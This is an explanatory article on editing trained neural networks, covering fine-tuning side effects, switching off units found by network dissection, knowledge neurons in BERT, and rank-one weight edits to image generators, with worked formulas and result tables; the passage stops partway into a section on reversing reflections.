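# Editing a trained neural network with a few examples: from unit removal to rank-one edits

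## What editing a model means and how an edit is judged

Model editing means changing one specific behaviour of a trained neural network while leaving the rest as it was. A neural network is a long calculation whose result depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, an algorithm runs the network on many examples, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After training, the weights normally stay fixed. An edit might then stop an image generator from drawing a particular object, correct a classifier's mistakes on one kind of photograph, or change a fact that a language model states.

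Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues (2020) point out in *Editable Neural Networks* that misclassifying one image hardly matters in a research benchmark, but the same error in a self-driving car can kill a pedestrian. They add that such errors are hard to fix because in most networks every prediction depends on all the weights, so a change that corrects one prediction can spoil others.

The obvious remedy is to correct the training data and train again. *Modifying Memories in Transformer Models* (Zhu, Rawat and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a language model that has memorised who holds the marathon world record. When another runner breaks the record, somebody has to find and change the passages that name the old holder in an enormous, unstructured body of text, then pay for the whole training run again to update one fact. At the other extreme, an engineer can put a lookup table in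 front of the network that lists known bad inputs with their correct outputs. This costs almost nothing, but the table catches only the inputs it lists, so it misses a reworded question or a photograph of the same object from another angle.

Fine-tuning lies between these and means continuing ordinary training on a few new examples. It takes little compute and usually fixes the examples themselves, but it can badly damage the model's other answers. Zhu and colleagues took BERT-Base, a language model with 110 million weights that fills in missing words, and trained it on a large collection of facts until it got 50.50% of them right. They then altered 32 of the facts and fine-tuned the model on only those, updating just the first of its twelve blocks of layers. Afterward it got 77.50% of the altered facts right but only 0.37% of the others. The fine-tuning objective did not include the unaltered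 facts, so it did nothing to preserve them.

Sinitsin and colleagues measured milder damage in an image classifier with a test error of 6.3%. They made 1,000 separate edits, each forcing a random (so mostly wrong) label onto one test image, using at most ten steps of plain gradient descent, the basic training algorithm. The edits succeeded 98.8% of the time, in three or four steps on average, and each shifted the error over the whole test set by an average of 3.8 percentage points. Using a different rule for step size and changing only one group of layers cut that shift to 1.77 points, while Adam, a widely used training algorithm, produced a shift of 19.4 points. The harm from fine-tuning therefore depends on how the weights are changed, and much editing research looks for which weights to change, and in which direction, to reduce it.

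### Weights, activations and units

Each layer of a network takes a list of numbers (a vector), multiplies it by a matrix of weights, and applies a simple nonlinear step, such as replacing every negative number with zero. The results are the layer's activations, which form the input to the next layer. The activations change with each input to the network, while the weights stay the same. A unit is one output channel of a layer and has its own activation.

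Convolutional networks, which handle images, keep the layout of the picture as a grid. Each filter in a layer is a small block of weights that slides over the grid and produces one number per position, which is high where the patch underneath fits the filter's pattern. Each filter makes one unit, so a unit's activation here is a map of numbers. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) examines VGG-16, a scene classifier with thirteen convolutional layers followed by three ordinary ones. The last convolutional layer contains 512 units. Their activations at a single position, written as a column, form a feature vector, which encodes what the network has computed about that part of the picture. An image generator works in the opposite direction. One that Bau and colleagues examined uses fifteen convolutional layers to turn 512 random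 numbers into a picture of an imaginary kitchen.

Language models of the GPT type are transformers. A transformer first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector. This vector is the token's hidden state, and every layer updates it by adding two things:

h′ = h + a + m

Here h is the token's old state and h′ the new one. The term a comes from attention, which gathers information from the states of other tokens (in GPT models, only the token itself and those before it). The term m comes from the MLP layer, which processes each token separately through two weight matrices:

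m = W₂ σ( W₁ γ(h + a) )

The function γ rescales the vector, and σ is the nonlinear step. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's state into a probability for every possible next token. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) gives the example prompt "The Space Needle is located in the city of", after which most of the probability should go to "Seattle". The MLP layer at the word "of" has no direct access to the words "Space Needle". Attention, in the same layer or an earlier one, must have brought in any information about them that the MLP can use.

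### What counts as an edit

*A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks* (Mazzia, Pedrani and colleagues, 2023) gives a definition of editing that covers most of the field. An editing method takes a model f₀ and a pair (xₑ, yₑ), where xₑ is an input and yₑ is an output that f₀ does not currently give for it, and returns a new model fₑ. The edit is successful if fₑ(xₑ) = yₑ.

The example that specifies the change is called the exemplar. For a language model, it is typically one sentence or question with its new ending. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021), in *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, instead use a pair of images, such as a car with ordinary wheels and the same picture with wooden wheels put in. The method uses the pair to make the classifier treat wooden wheels like ordinary ones, and nobody has to supply the label "car". The usual way to change a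 classifier is to gather more data. For example, classifiers tend to associate cows with grass because cows are usually photographed in pastures, and correcting this with more data means finding pictures of cows on beaches. Even then, there is no way to tell in advance how far the change will generalise. Santurkar and colleagues ask, for instance, whether a model fine-tuned on cars with wooden wheels would also recognise a scooter or a truck with them.

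Most methods edit a model by changing its weights, often in a single layer. A blunter method is to switch units off. Bau and colleagues force a chosen unit to output zero for every input and leave the rest of the network unchanged, with no retraining. This is equivalent to a very restricted weight change, in which every weight that reads from the unit is set to zero. Switching off a unit can remove something but can't specify what should replace it.

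Another approach leaves the model unchanged and stores the corrections outside it. *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) keeps the edits in a list. A small classifier checks whether a new input relates to any of them. If it does, a second small network produces the answer; otherwise the original model does. This works like a lookup table, but with learned matching instead of exact matching. Whether to call the result an edited model is partly a matter of taste, because it behaves like one for the user but the old fact is still in the weights.

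### Efficacy, generalisation and specificity

*Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) explains what a good edit would do using the example of a language model trained in 2019. Asked "Who is the prime minister of the UK?", the model might well give Theresa May a higher probability than Boris Johnson, who was prime minister when the paper was written. The exemplar for the edit is that question paired with the answer "Boris Johnson".

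Efficacy means that the edited model gives the requested answer to that exact question. Generalisation means that it also gives that answer to "Who is the UK PM?" and to other inputs the edit should cover. Specificity means that its answer to "What sports team does Messi play for?" stays the same. Many papers call these three properties reliability, generality and locality. Sinitsin and colleagues had also asked for efficiency in time and memory. Mazzia and colleagues complain that academic work tends to neglect efficiency, though it is one of the main reasons for editing a model instead of retraining it.

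The hard part of judging an edit is deciding where generalisation ends and specificity begins. In their 2022 work on stored edits, Mitchell and colleagues define the scope of an edit as the set of inputs whose true answer the edit affects. Paraphrases are the easiest inputs in this set. If an edit makes Boris Johnson the UK prime minister, its scope also includes "Where is Boris Johnson the PM?" and "True or false: Theresa May is the UK PM". Neither should be answered "Boris Johnson", so a model that has only learned to produce that name will fail on both. Inputs outside the scope also vary in difficulty. After an edit to the classification of a ship, the USS Lawrence, a question about another ship, the USS Sumner, is a much harder test than a question about mountains. Meng and colleagues make a similar complaint about a common benchmark that draws its unrelated facts from a very large pool,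 because an edit mostly damages facts closely related to the edited one, and random facts seldom are. A high specificity score therefore means little unless we know how the unrelated questions were chosen.

De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021) argue in *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models* that overall test accuracy is not an adequate measure of specificity, and they seem right. If an edit breaks a hundred correct answers and repairs a hundred wrong ones, accuracy stays the same even though two hundred answers have changed. De Cao et al. instead compare the edited model's predictions with the original model's, right or wrong, because people running a system may have tested the original predictions extensively. In their worked example, the original model gives "Namibia" as the capital of Namibia, and the edit should change this to "Windhoek" and leave every other answer unchanged, including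 the wrong ones.

Some tests of efficacy require the new answer to be the model's most probable answer. Others, including the main one in Meng and colleagues' work, require only that the new answer be more probable than the old one, which is easier to satisfy.

### Why all three have to be measured together

Efficacy is easy to combine with either specificity or generalisation if the other is ignored. The lookup table has perfect efficacy and specificity, since it returns "Boris Johnson" for one exact string of words and otherwise leaves the model alone, but it has no generalisation. A program that replies "Boris Johnson" to every question has perfect efficacy and handles every paraphrase, but it is useless because it gives the same answer to unrelated questions. Giving up efficacy does not clearly leave the other two intact. An unedited model keeps all its other answers, and it may well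 give the same answer whether the question says "prime minister" or "PM", but that answer is wrong. Under the strict definition of generalisation, which requires the new answer on the paraphrase, the unedited model fails on generalisation too.

Real methods make the same trade-offs less crudely. Zhu and colleagues tried to control fine-tuning by capping how far the weights could move from their original values. When the cap, δ, is very small, the model hardly changes, so it keeps the old facts but does not learn the new ones. When δ is very large, the cap has no effect, and accuracy on the untouched facts drops to almost zero, as it did in the experiment with 32 facts. The best compromise is somewhere in between and has to be found by trial.

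Meng and colleagues show both extremes in generated text. They gave GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, the false statement that Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine. After plain fine-tuning, the model described Curie as working in medicine under various wordings of the prompt, but it also described the work of Robert Millikan, another physicist, as a study of the human mind. (Before the edit it had called Millikan an astronomer, which was also wrong, but an edit about Curie should not have changed that.) Fine-tuning with a cap on the weight changes had the opposite fault. The model wrote that Curie worked with other scientists on vaccines when given one prompt, but that he discovered radium when the prompt was worded differently. Efficacy alone barely distinguishes the two methods, since both scored above 99% on the larger test set.

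Mitchell and colleagues report in *Fast Model Editing at Scale* that adding the original training data to the fine-tuning mix protects other behaviour better than fine-tuning on the edit alone, but that the edit still fails to generalise. The method also requires permanent access to the full training set.

### From pictures to facts

Early work was mostly on images. Sinitsin and colleagues tested their method on image classification and machine translation, and in the same year Bau and colleagues switched off units in classifiers and generators. In *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020) then changed a rule in an image generator using a handful of examples, or even one. They found that adjusting all the weights at once quickly overfitted to the look of those examples, so they restricted the change to one layer, which they treated as a memory that pairs keys with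 values. Santurkar and colleagues applied this approach to classifiers in 2021.

Work on editing facts in language models began at the end of 2020 with experiments by Zhu and colleagues. In 2021 De Cao and colleagues, and then Mitchell and colleagues, trained separate networks to produce the weight changes. In 2022 Meng and colleagues connected this work to the image work by applying the key-and-value view to the MLP layers of GPT models. David Bau co-wrote that paper and all three image studies by Bau and by Santurkar and their colleagues, which partly explains why its method for editing facts, such as those about the Space Needle, has so much in common with the method for making an image model draw trees on top of towers.

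The criteria have outlasted most of the methods. *LOKI* (2026) still lists reliability, generalisation and locality as the standard metrics. *ROSE* (2026) applies them to models that take both images and text, where an altered picture can serve as the paraphrase.

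## Switching off units in a scene classifier and an image generator

Switching off a unit is one of the simplest ways to edit a network, but it requires knowing which unit to switch off. Training does not label the 512 units in VGG-16's last convolutional layer. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) proposed labelling units automatically by checking what the picture shows wherever each unit is active. In 2020, Bau and colleagues used an updated version of this method to study which units matter, first in VGG-16 and then in image generators.

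### How network dissection labels a unit

The 2020 version first runs a large set of photographs through the network and records one unit's activation at every position in every photograph. The activation map in VGG-16's last convolutional layer is only 14 by 14 positions, so the method stretches it to the size of the photograph by interpolation. It then sets a threshold that the activation exceeds at 1% of all positions. In any one photograph, the positions above the threshold make up the unit's active region, which might cover the heads of all the people in the picture.

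Next, a separate segmentation network marks which parts of each photograph show a given concept. There are 1,825 concepts, including objects, parts of objects, materials and colours. The method scores the match between the unit and each concept by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two regions share divided by the area that either of them covers:

IoU(u, c) = P[ s_c(x, p) = 1 and a_u(x, p) > t_u ] / P[ s_c(x, p) = 1 or a_u(x, p) > t_u ]

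Here a_u(x, p) is the activation of unit u at position p in image x, t_u is the unit's threshold, and s_c(x, p) is 1 wherever the segmentation network finds concept c. P is the share of all positions in all images that meet the condition. The unit takes the label of its highest-scoring concept, and Bau and colleagues count it as a match if the score is above 4%. (The 2017 original used the top 0.5% of activations and images that people had labelled by hand.)

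A cut-off of 4% is lenient, since two regions of equal size reach it when they share just under 8% of their area. A unit with a low score can still be useful. Unit 150 matched airplanes with an IoU of only 9.0%, but when Bau and colleagues tested it on a different collection of photographs, a simple threshold on its peak activation distinguished airplanes from other objects with 85.6% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The network had been trained only on the names of scenes, such as "airfield" and "hangar", without any airplane labels.

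### Removing the units behind ski resorts

A high IoU shows that a unit and a concept occur together, but not that the network uses the unit. To test this, Bau and colleagues switched off the 512 units one at a time and measured how well VGG-16, which sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, could still tell each kind from the others. For ski resorts, the four units whose removal reduced accuracy most were labeled snow, mountain, house and tree.

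Removing those four units together cut accuracy on ski resorts from 81.4% to 64.0%. Removing the 20 most important units cut it to 53.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing in this two-way test. Accuracy over all scenes, where the network chooses among 365 answers and chance is 0.27%, fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. Bau and colleagues then removed the 492 least important units instead. With the remaining 20, the network still recognised ski resorts with 77.7% accuracy, but its accuracy over all scenes fell to 2.1%. When they repeated the first test for every kind of scene, removing the 20 units most important to each one cut accuracy on that scene to 53.0% on average.

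The edit appears to have high efficacy, but its specificity is lower than the small change in overall accuracy suggests. The test set has 100 photographs of each scene, or 36,500 in all, so a fall of 0.7 percentage points means roughly 250 more mistakes. At most 100 of those can be ski resorts. The rest must come from other scenes that relied on the same units, which is unsurprising because the units respond to snow, trees and houses.

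Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, had already measured this kind of sharing one unit at a time. In AlexNet, an older and smaller classifier, they removed a unit that responds to beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23% and on bedrooms by 15%. Removing a waterfall unit halved accuracy on waterfalls and also reduced it on fountains and hot springs. For more than half the units in that layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one scene by over 10%. Earlier researchers had found that units tuned to a single class hardly affect overall accuracy, and had doubted whether such units were worth studying. Zhou and colleagues confirmed the finding but showed that overall accuracy is a poor measure of a unit's importance, because removing one unit can sharply lower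 accuracy on particular classes.

### Removing trees and adding doors

In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, a generator learns to produce pictures by training against a second network, which is trained to distinguish them from real photographs. Dissecting the generator works much as before, except that a unit's activation comes before the picture, so the method compares the region where the unit is active with objects in the finished picture.

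Bau and colleagues ranked the 512 units in an early layer of a church-exterior generator by their IoU with trees. Switching off the top 20 reduced the area of trees by 53.3% over 10,000 random pictures. The pictures looked about as realistic as before, and the buildings stayed where they were. Where a tree had stood in front of a church, the generator now drew the wall and windows behind it. Bau and colleagues suggest that the generator had computed these hidden details all along. Later layers may instead fill the gap to match the surroundings once the tree signal is gone, and the pictures alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

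Ranking units by IoU can pick out ones that merely accompany an object. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, searched directly for units that cause it. They measured the effect of a set of units as the difference

δ = E[ s_c(x_on) ] − E[ s_c(x_off) ]

where x_on is the picture with the units forced on, x_off is the same picture with them forced to zero, and E is the average over many pictures and positions. Trying every possible set of 20 units would take far too long. Instead, they gave each unit a coefficient between 0 and 1 for how strongly to intervene on it, and used gradient descent to find coefficients that made δ large, with a penalty to keep the set small.

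How well removal worked depended on the object and the scene. In a generator of conference rooms, switching off 20 units erased most people, curtains and windows, but tables and chairs only became smaller or sparser. Windows were much harder to remove from bedrooms. Bau and colleagues guess that a generator is less able to leave out objects that define the scene, such as chairs, which nearly all conference rooms have.

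Removing units worked best when the goal was only to delete something. Some of the generator's units produced blotches in its images, and a person found 20 of these units in about ten minutes by looking at the images that activated each unit most. Switching them off improved the Fréchet Inception Distance, a standard measure of how far generated images are from real ones, from 43.16 to 27.14 (lower is better). Switching off 20 random units left it at 43.17. The test used images in which the faulty units were especially active, so the improvement on ordinary output was probably smaller.

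Units can also be forced on. In the 2020 study, Bau and colleagues set 20 door units in the church generator to high values at one position at a time. On a building, this usually produced a door whose size and style fitted the wall, most easily where there was already a window. On a tree or in the sky, it produced almost nothing. Some later layer must have suppressed the signal, although Bau and colleagues could not explain how in their 2018 paper. This suppression helps keep edited pictures plausible, but it also prevents a user from adding a door to a tree this way. Bau and colleagues used this behavior in a painting program, in which a user brushes a dome onto a church and the generator works out the details.

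The painting program changes one picture at a time and leaves the generator as it was. Permanently switching off the tree units affects every picture the generator will make, but removing units never lets the user choose what appears instead. In some of the generators from 2018, removing window units left paintings on the wall in place of the windows. *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* later compared unit removal with another way to delete content, a rank-one change to the weights, on the task of removing watermarks.

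### Knowledge neurons in a language model

The MLP layers of a language model also have units, or neurons, which are the numbers that pass from the first weight matrix to the second. BERT-Base has 3,072 in each of its twelve layers. Each neuron multiplies its own column of the second matrix, W₂, and the layer adds the scaled columns to the token's hidden state. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, asked whether a handful of these neurons carry a particular fact, such as that Dublin is the capital of Ireland.

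They gave BERT a sentence with the answer blanked out, such as "The capital of Ireland is __", and scored each neuron by

Attr(w) = w̄ ∫₀¹ ∂P(αw̄)/∂w dα

where w̄ is the neuron's normal activation on that sentence and P(w) is the probability of the right answer when the neuron has activation w. Since only one neuron varies in this formula, the integral works out to P(w̄) − P(0). In other words, the score is the probability that the model would lose if someone switched the neuron off. (Dai and colleagues approximate the integral in 20 steps.)

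For each sentence, they kept the neurons with at least a fifth of the top score. Some of these might respond to grammar or to particular words, so they repeated the search with differently worded sentences about the same fact and kept only the neurons found for most of the sentences. This left 4.13 neurons per fact on average, mostly in the top layers. That average partly reflects how they set the cut-off, which they adjusted for each relation until the average lay between two and five. The overlap between facts is more informative. Two facts about the same relation, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 neurons on average, while facts about different relations shared 0.09.

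Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 29.03%, and doubling their activations raised it by 31.17%. When Dai and colleagues instead chose neurons just for being highly active, switching them off lowered the probability by 1.47%. The search therefore finds neurons that affect the answer, but a 29% relative drop in probability will often leave the right answer the most likely one.

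Dai and colleagues also tried to replace facts. For each chosen neuron i, they changed its column of W₂:

vᵢ′ = vᵢ − t + 8t′

Here t and t′ are the vectors that BERT uses for the old and the new answer. To avoid changing related facts, the edit left out neurons shared by 10% or more of the facts with the same relation. The model stopped giving its old answer in 48.5% of cases but gave the requested one in only 34.4%. When random neurons were edited instead, the requested answer never came first.

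Erasing a whole relation, such as where people were born, worked rather better. Setting the columns of 20 neurons to zero raised perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts the text, by 106.6% on places of birth and 1.1% on other relations. For places of work, the figures were 141.2% and 10.1%, so the neurons erased for one relation also affected others. *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) reports a similar trade-off in models that handle images as well as text. Switching off the neurons chosen by an earlier method disturbed other knowledge least, but it also suppressed the target less.

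Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, ran the same search on grammar. In BERT, they found one neuron for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those". Switching off the plural neuron made plural words such as "both" and "several" less likely, as expected of a neuron for grammatical number. But it also made "scattered" less likely, which is not a plural word but tends to come before plural nouns. Niu and colleagues conclude that such neurons store patterns of which words occur together, and that calling this knowledge goes too far. That is partly an argument about the word "knowledge". A more serious finding for editing is that suppressing these neurons reversed at most 5.2% of the model's choices between a correct and an incorrect form.

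### How well single units match single concepts

All of this relies on individual units being meaningful parts of the network. The 2017 dissection study tested this by comparing the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer with random mixtures of them. A random rotation, which replaces each unit with a weighted mixture of all 256, reduced the number of distinct concepts with a matching unit by 80%, so the original units match concepts better than random mixtures do. But a network can perform well without units that people can name, because the rotation destroys no information and a network whose next layer undid it would classify exactly as well.

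Many units have no clear name. In the 2018 work on generators, people described the 512 units in one layer of a living-room generator. Only 201 units had a word that at least half of their descriptions shared. Dissection gave a confident label to 154 of those units, and raters accepted 149 of the labels.

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) argue in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* that even the clearest units should not be called object detectors. Of the 60 photographs that most activated one AlexNet unit, 59 showed Monarch butterflies. But the data contained 1,241 photographs of Monarchs, and 72 of them did not activate the unit at all. At the threshold that best separated butterflies from everything else, more than 99% of the photographs above it showed something else. That figure partly reflects how rare butterflies were among the 721,536 photographs. A unit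 that responded to just 1% of the others would still pick out nearly six of them for every butterfly. The missed butterflies are stronger evidence against calling the unit a detector. If a unit does not activate for some pictures of an object, switching it off cannot affect how the network treats those pictures.

Units in newer and larger image models are no easier to interpret. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, showed people example images for 767 units from nine models and asked which of two new images would activate the unit more. People were right about 80% of the time when choosing between the most and the least activating images, and no model did better than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old. Accuracy dropped sharply when the images came from slightly less extreme activations, starting at the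 99th percentile. Dissection also uses only the strongest activations, so its labels may describe little beyond what activates a unit most.

A unit that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic. According to *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), real networks often have both polysemantic and cleanly interpretable units in the same layer, and the units in the first MLP layer of language models are often extremely polysemantic. One possible cause is superposition, which *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) defines as a layer representing more features than it has dimensions. But *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that polysemantic units do not prove superposition, because rotating a set of perpendicular features is enough to produce them. In either case, a concept lies along a direction that involves several units, so zeroing one of them removes part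 of the concept and part of whatever else that unit contributes to.

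## Rewriting one rule in an image generator

Changing weights lets a user choose what replaces an object, which switching off units does not. In *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, Bau and colleagues let a user make such a change by selecting parts of a few generated pictures. They worked mainly with StyleGANv2, a GAN with 30 million weights, using versions already trained on photographs of horses, churches or faces.

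### Giving a horse a hat

In one example, a user puts hats on horses. The user finds a rider wearing a helmet in a picture from the horse generator and brushes over the helmet to copy it. The user then pastes it onto a horse's head in another generated picture and marks the heads of four more horses to show where else the change should apply. Updating the weights of one layer of the generator takes about eight seconds on a single graphics card. After that, the generator produces hat-wearing horses of various shapes, sizes and poses.

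The user supplies no labels and no new photographs. According to Bau and colleagues, the training data contains no hats on horses and the unedited generator never produces one. A stray example among two million photographs is hard to rule out, but if the generator never produced a horse in a hat before, the edit has done more than make a rare kind of picture common.

The pasted picture is the exemplar. The method shrinks the copied region to the resolution of the chosen layer and takes the layer's output for the helmet as the target. It also records the layer's input at the horse's head. After the edit, the layer should output helmet features when it receives horse-head features, and its output for other inputs should stay the same.

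### A layer as a memory of keys and values

To find such an edit, Bau and colleagues treat the layer's weight matrix W as a memory. The vector that enters it at one position is a key k, and the vector it returns is a value v = Wk. In one of their examples, the layer has 512 input channels, 256 output channels and 3-by-3 filters. Each key then has 512 numbers, and each value has 256 × 3 × 3 = 2,304, because one input position affects a 3-by-3 patch of the output. Reshaping the weights into a 2,304-by-512 matrix does not change the calculation.

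The simplest memory of this kind has keys of length one that are all perpendicular to each other. The matrix

W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + v₃k₃ᵀ + …

stores every pair without error. When it multiplies k₁, the product k₁ᵀk₁ is 1 and the products with all the other keys are 0, which leaves exactly v₁. To store another pair, one adds v\*k\*ᵀ, and if k\* is perpendicular to the existing keys, their values do not change.

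A layer with 512 input channels has room for only 512 perpendicular keys, but it receives a new key at every position of every picture. Most of these keys overlap. Teuvo Kohonen, who studied such memories in the early 1970s, dealt with overlapping keys by accepting some error and choosing the matrix that makes the total squared error smallest. With all the keys as the columns of a matrix K, and their values as the columns of V, that means minimising ‖V − WK‖². The best W satisfies

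WKKᵀ = VKᵀ

The matrix C = KKᵀ holds the key statistics, which record how often and how strongly each direction occurs among the keys.

Although nobody trained the generator by solving this equation, the equation holds if V contains whatever the layer now returns for each key, since then V = WK. The memory view therefore doesn't require any particular theory of how training stored things. It does require that a key at one position control what appears around that position, largely independently of its neighbours. Bau and colleagues checked this by rendering small patches of features in isolation and comparing the results with patches cut from whole pictures. The match was good enough in layers 6 to 11 of StyleGANv2 and from layer 4 upward in Progressive GAN, the older generator they used for kitchens.

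### Deriving the rank-one update

Now suppose the user wants the key k\* to return a new value v\*. The new matrix W′ should meet this demand exactly and otherwise keep the error on the old pairs as small as possible:

minimise ‖V − W′K‖² subject to W′k\* = v\*

This is a least-squares problem with a constraint. The standard technique, Lagrange multipliers, adds one unknown vector Λ and gives

W′C = VKᵀ + Λk\*ᵀ

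The old matrix satisfies WC = VKᵀ. Subtracting this leaves (W′ − W)C = Λk\*ᵀ. Multiplying on the right by C⁻¹, and using the fact that C is symmetric, gives the update:

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

The added term is one column vector times one row vector, so it is a rank-one update. To find Λ, multiply both sides by k\* and set the result equal to v\*:

Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The row vector C⁻¹k\* depends on the key and the key statistics but not on the new value. It determines which inputs the edit affects, and Λ determines how the layer's output changes for those inputs. C depends only on the layer, so the method can compute it once and reuse it for every edit. In the 512-channel layer above, fixing the row vector reduces the free parameters from about 1.18 million weights to the 2,304 entries of Λ.

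The same algebra shows the effect on any other key k:

(W′ − W)k = (v\* − Wk\*) × (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

Every key's value shifts along the same line as the requested change. The fraction on the right determines how far, and it is zero only for keys perpendicular to C⁻¹k\*.

A two-dimensional example shows the effect of C. Let W be the identity matrix, which returns every key unchanged, and suppose the layer has received the key (1, 0) four times and the key (0, 1) once. Then C = diag(4, 1). The user wants the key k\* = (1, 1) to return v\* = (1, 3) instead of (1, 1). The steps are:

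C⁻¹k\* = (0.25, 1)

(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\* = 0.25 + 1 = 1.25

Λ = ((1, 3) − (1, 1)) / 1.25 = (0, 1.6)

W′ = [[1, 0], [0.4, 2.6]]

The new matrix returns (1, 3) for (1, 1), as requested. It returns (1, 0.4) for the common key (1, 0), a shift of 0.4, and (0, 2.6) for the rare key (0, 1), a shift of 1.6. If we ignore C and use k\* as the row vector, the edit still succeeds, but the outputs for both keys shift by 1. Over the five stored keys, the total squared shift is 4 × 0.4² + 1.6² = 3.2 with C and 5 without it.

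So the update protects common keys more than rare ones, which is sensible if the aim is to keep most pictures the same. However, an unusual object whose key resembles the edited one changes more than it would if the method ignored C.

### From one matrix to a working edit

A real layer also has nonlinear steps after the matrix multiplication, so the formula for Λ no longer applies. Bau and colleagues keep the row vector d = C⁻¹k\* and search for Λ by gradient descent, minimising

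‖v\* − f(k\*; W + Λdᵀ)‖

where f is the whole layer. The proof that the edit does the least possible damage covers only the linear part. Even there, it concerns changes in the layer's output, which may not match how different the final picture looks.

In practice, a less direct version of this search gave better specificity. It adjusts all the layer's weights freely for ten steps, discards any part of the change that doesn't fit the allowed form, and repeats this cycle for a total of about 2,000 steps.

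The marked context regions determine d. Their keys differ a little because, for example, one horse faces left and another stands in shade. The method first rescales the keys by C^(−1/2), so that directions common in all pictures count for less. It then finds the direction that the rescaled keys share most strongly and multiplies it by C^(−1/2) again to get d. With a single key, this gives C⁻¹k\* up to a constant factor. For larger changes, the method can keep several directions, which gives the edit a rank above one. Removing glasses from faces took three directions, and the side arms of some glasses still remained.

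### Domes, spires, trees and smiles

Bau and colleagues measured three edits on 10,000 generated pictures each. In the church generator, they replaced domes with pointed spires (a rank-ten edit) or with trees (rank one). In the face generator, they replaced closed lips with an open-mouthed smile.

A segmentation network counted how many dome pixels in the church images had changed to the intended category, and a classifier counted smiles in the face images. To measure specificity, the researchers hid the region that was supposed to change and compared the rest with the unedited picture using LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look that is zero for identical ones.

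They compared their method with fine-tuning all the generator's weights, and with optimising one layer's weights without fixing the direction of the change. A third baseline left the generator unchanged and used Neural Best-Buddies, a program that finds matching points in two pictures, to copy the pasted pixels into each new picture.

| Method | Smiling faces | LPIPS | Domes to spires | LPIPS | Domes to trees | LPIPS |
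|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bau and colleagues' edit | 84.37% | 0.04 | 92.03% | 0.02 | 48.65% | 0.03 |
| Same row vector, direct search for Λ | 87.44% | 0.14 | 80.03% | 0.10 | 59.43% | 0.13 |
| One layer, any direction | 90.94% | 0.30 | 80.69% | 0.29 | 41.32% | 0.45 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 85.78% | 0.40 | 41.16% | 0.36 | 10.16% | 0.31 |
| Copying pixels | 94.81% | 0.32 | 69.99% | 0.08 | 46.44% | 0.09 |
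| Unedited generator | 78.37% | – | – | – | – | – |

On smiles, fine-tuning did slightly better than the edit, and optimising one layer freely did better still. But both methods changed the faces far more outside the mouth, with LPIPS scores of 0.40 for fine-tuning and 0.30 for the single layer, against 0.04 for the edit. Online workers comparing pairs of pictures judged the fully fine-tuned one more realistic than the edited one only 8.7% of the time. They were evenly split between edited and unedited faces, so the edit did not make the faces look less real.

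The gain in smiles was small, though. The unedited generator already drew smiles on 78.37% of faces, and the edit raised this by six percentage points, equal to a little over a quarter of the faces that were not smiling. The measure may understate the change, because opening the mouth of a face that was already smiling does not add to the count.

Fine-tuning all the weights was much worse on both counts for domes, probably because it overfitted to the one pasted example. The 92.03% figure for spires may include plain roofs, because the segmentation network counted any dome pixel that had become "building". Workers preferred the unedited churches to those with new spires in 63.8% of comparisons, so this edit made the images somewhat less realistic.

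Putting trees on towers was harder, and just under half the dome pixels became trees. Searching for Λ directly raised the share to 59.43% but caused about four times as much change elsewhere. Marking several context regions also mattered most for this edit. When the direction came from a single picture, the share fell from 48.65% to 39.72%, whereas for spires it fell only from 92.03% to 90.14%.

The comparison with fine-tuning somewhat favours the new method. Both fine-tuning baselines minimised only the error on the pasted example, with no penalty for changing other pictures, while the edit uses C to limit such changes. A baseline with that penalty would have been a harder test, and would have helped separate the benefit of the rank-one form from the benefit of trying to limit changes to other pictures.

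### Removing watermarks

Some of the church generator's training photographs had watermarks, and the generator learned to draw them. Bau and colleagues counted 64 pictures with visible text in the middle and 26 with text at the bottom among 1,000 generated pictures.

They first tried removing units. They marked the text in ten pictures and found the 60 units most closely associated with it. Switching off the top 30 removed all the text in the middle but left six watermarks at the bottom. Switching off all 60 left four watermarks and began to distort the churches.

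The ten marked pictures supplied the direction for the rank-one edit. The exemplar was one picture from which switching off the 30 units had removed the text. The edit removed every watermark, in the middle and at the bottom, and appeared to change the churches little. Bau and colleagues had expected only a rough approximation of the 30-unit change it was copying.

A likely reason is that a rank-one edit responds to one combination of units, while switching units off also removes whatever else they help to draw. But the counts cover only the watermarks. Bau and colleagues judged the effect on the churches from example pictures rather than measuring it as they had for the domes.

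### Reversing reflections

The last experiment changed a relationship between two distant parts of a picture. The kitchen generator draws reflections on shiny tabletops when there are bright windows. Adding a window by turning on the units associated with windows makes reflections appear too.

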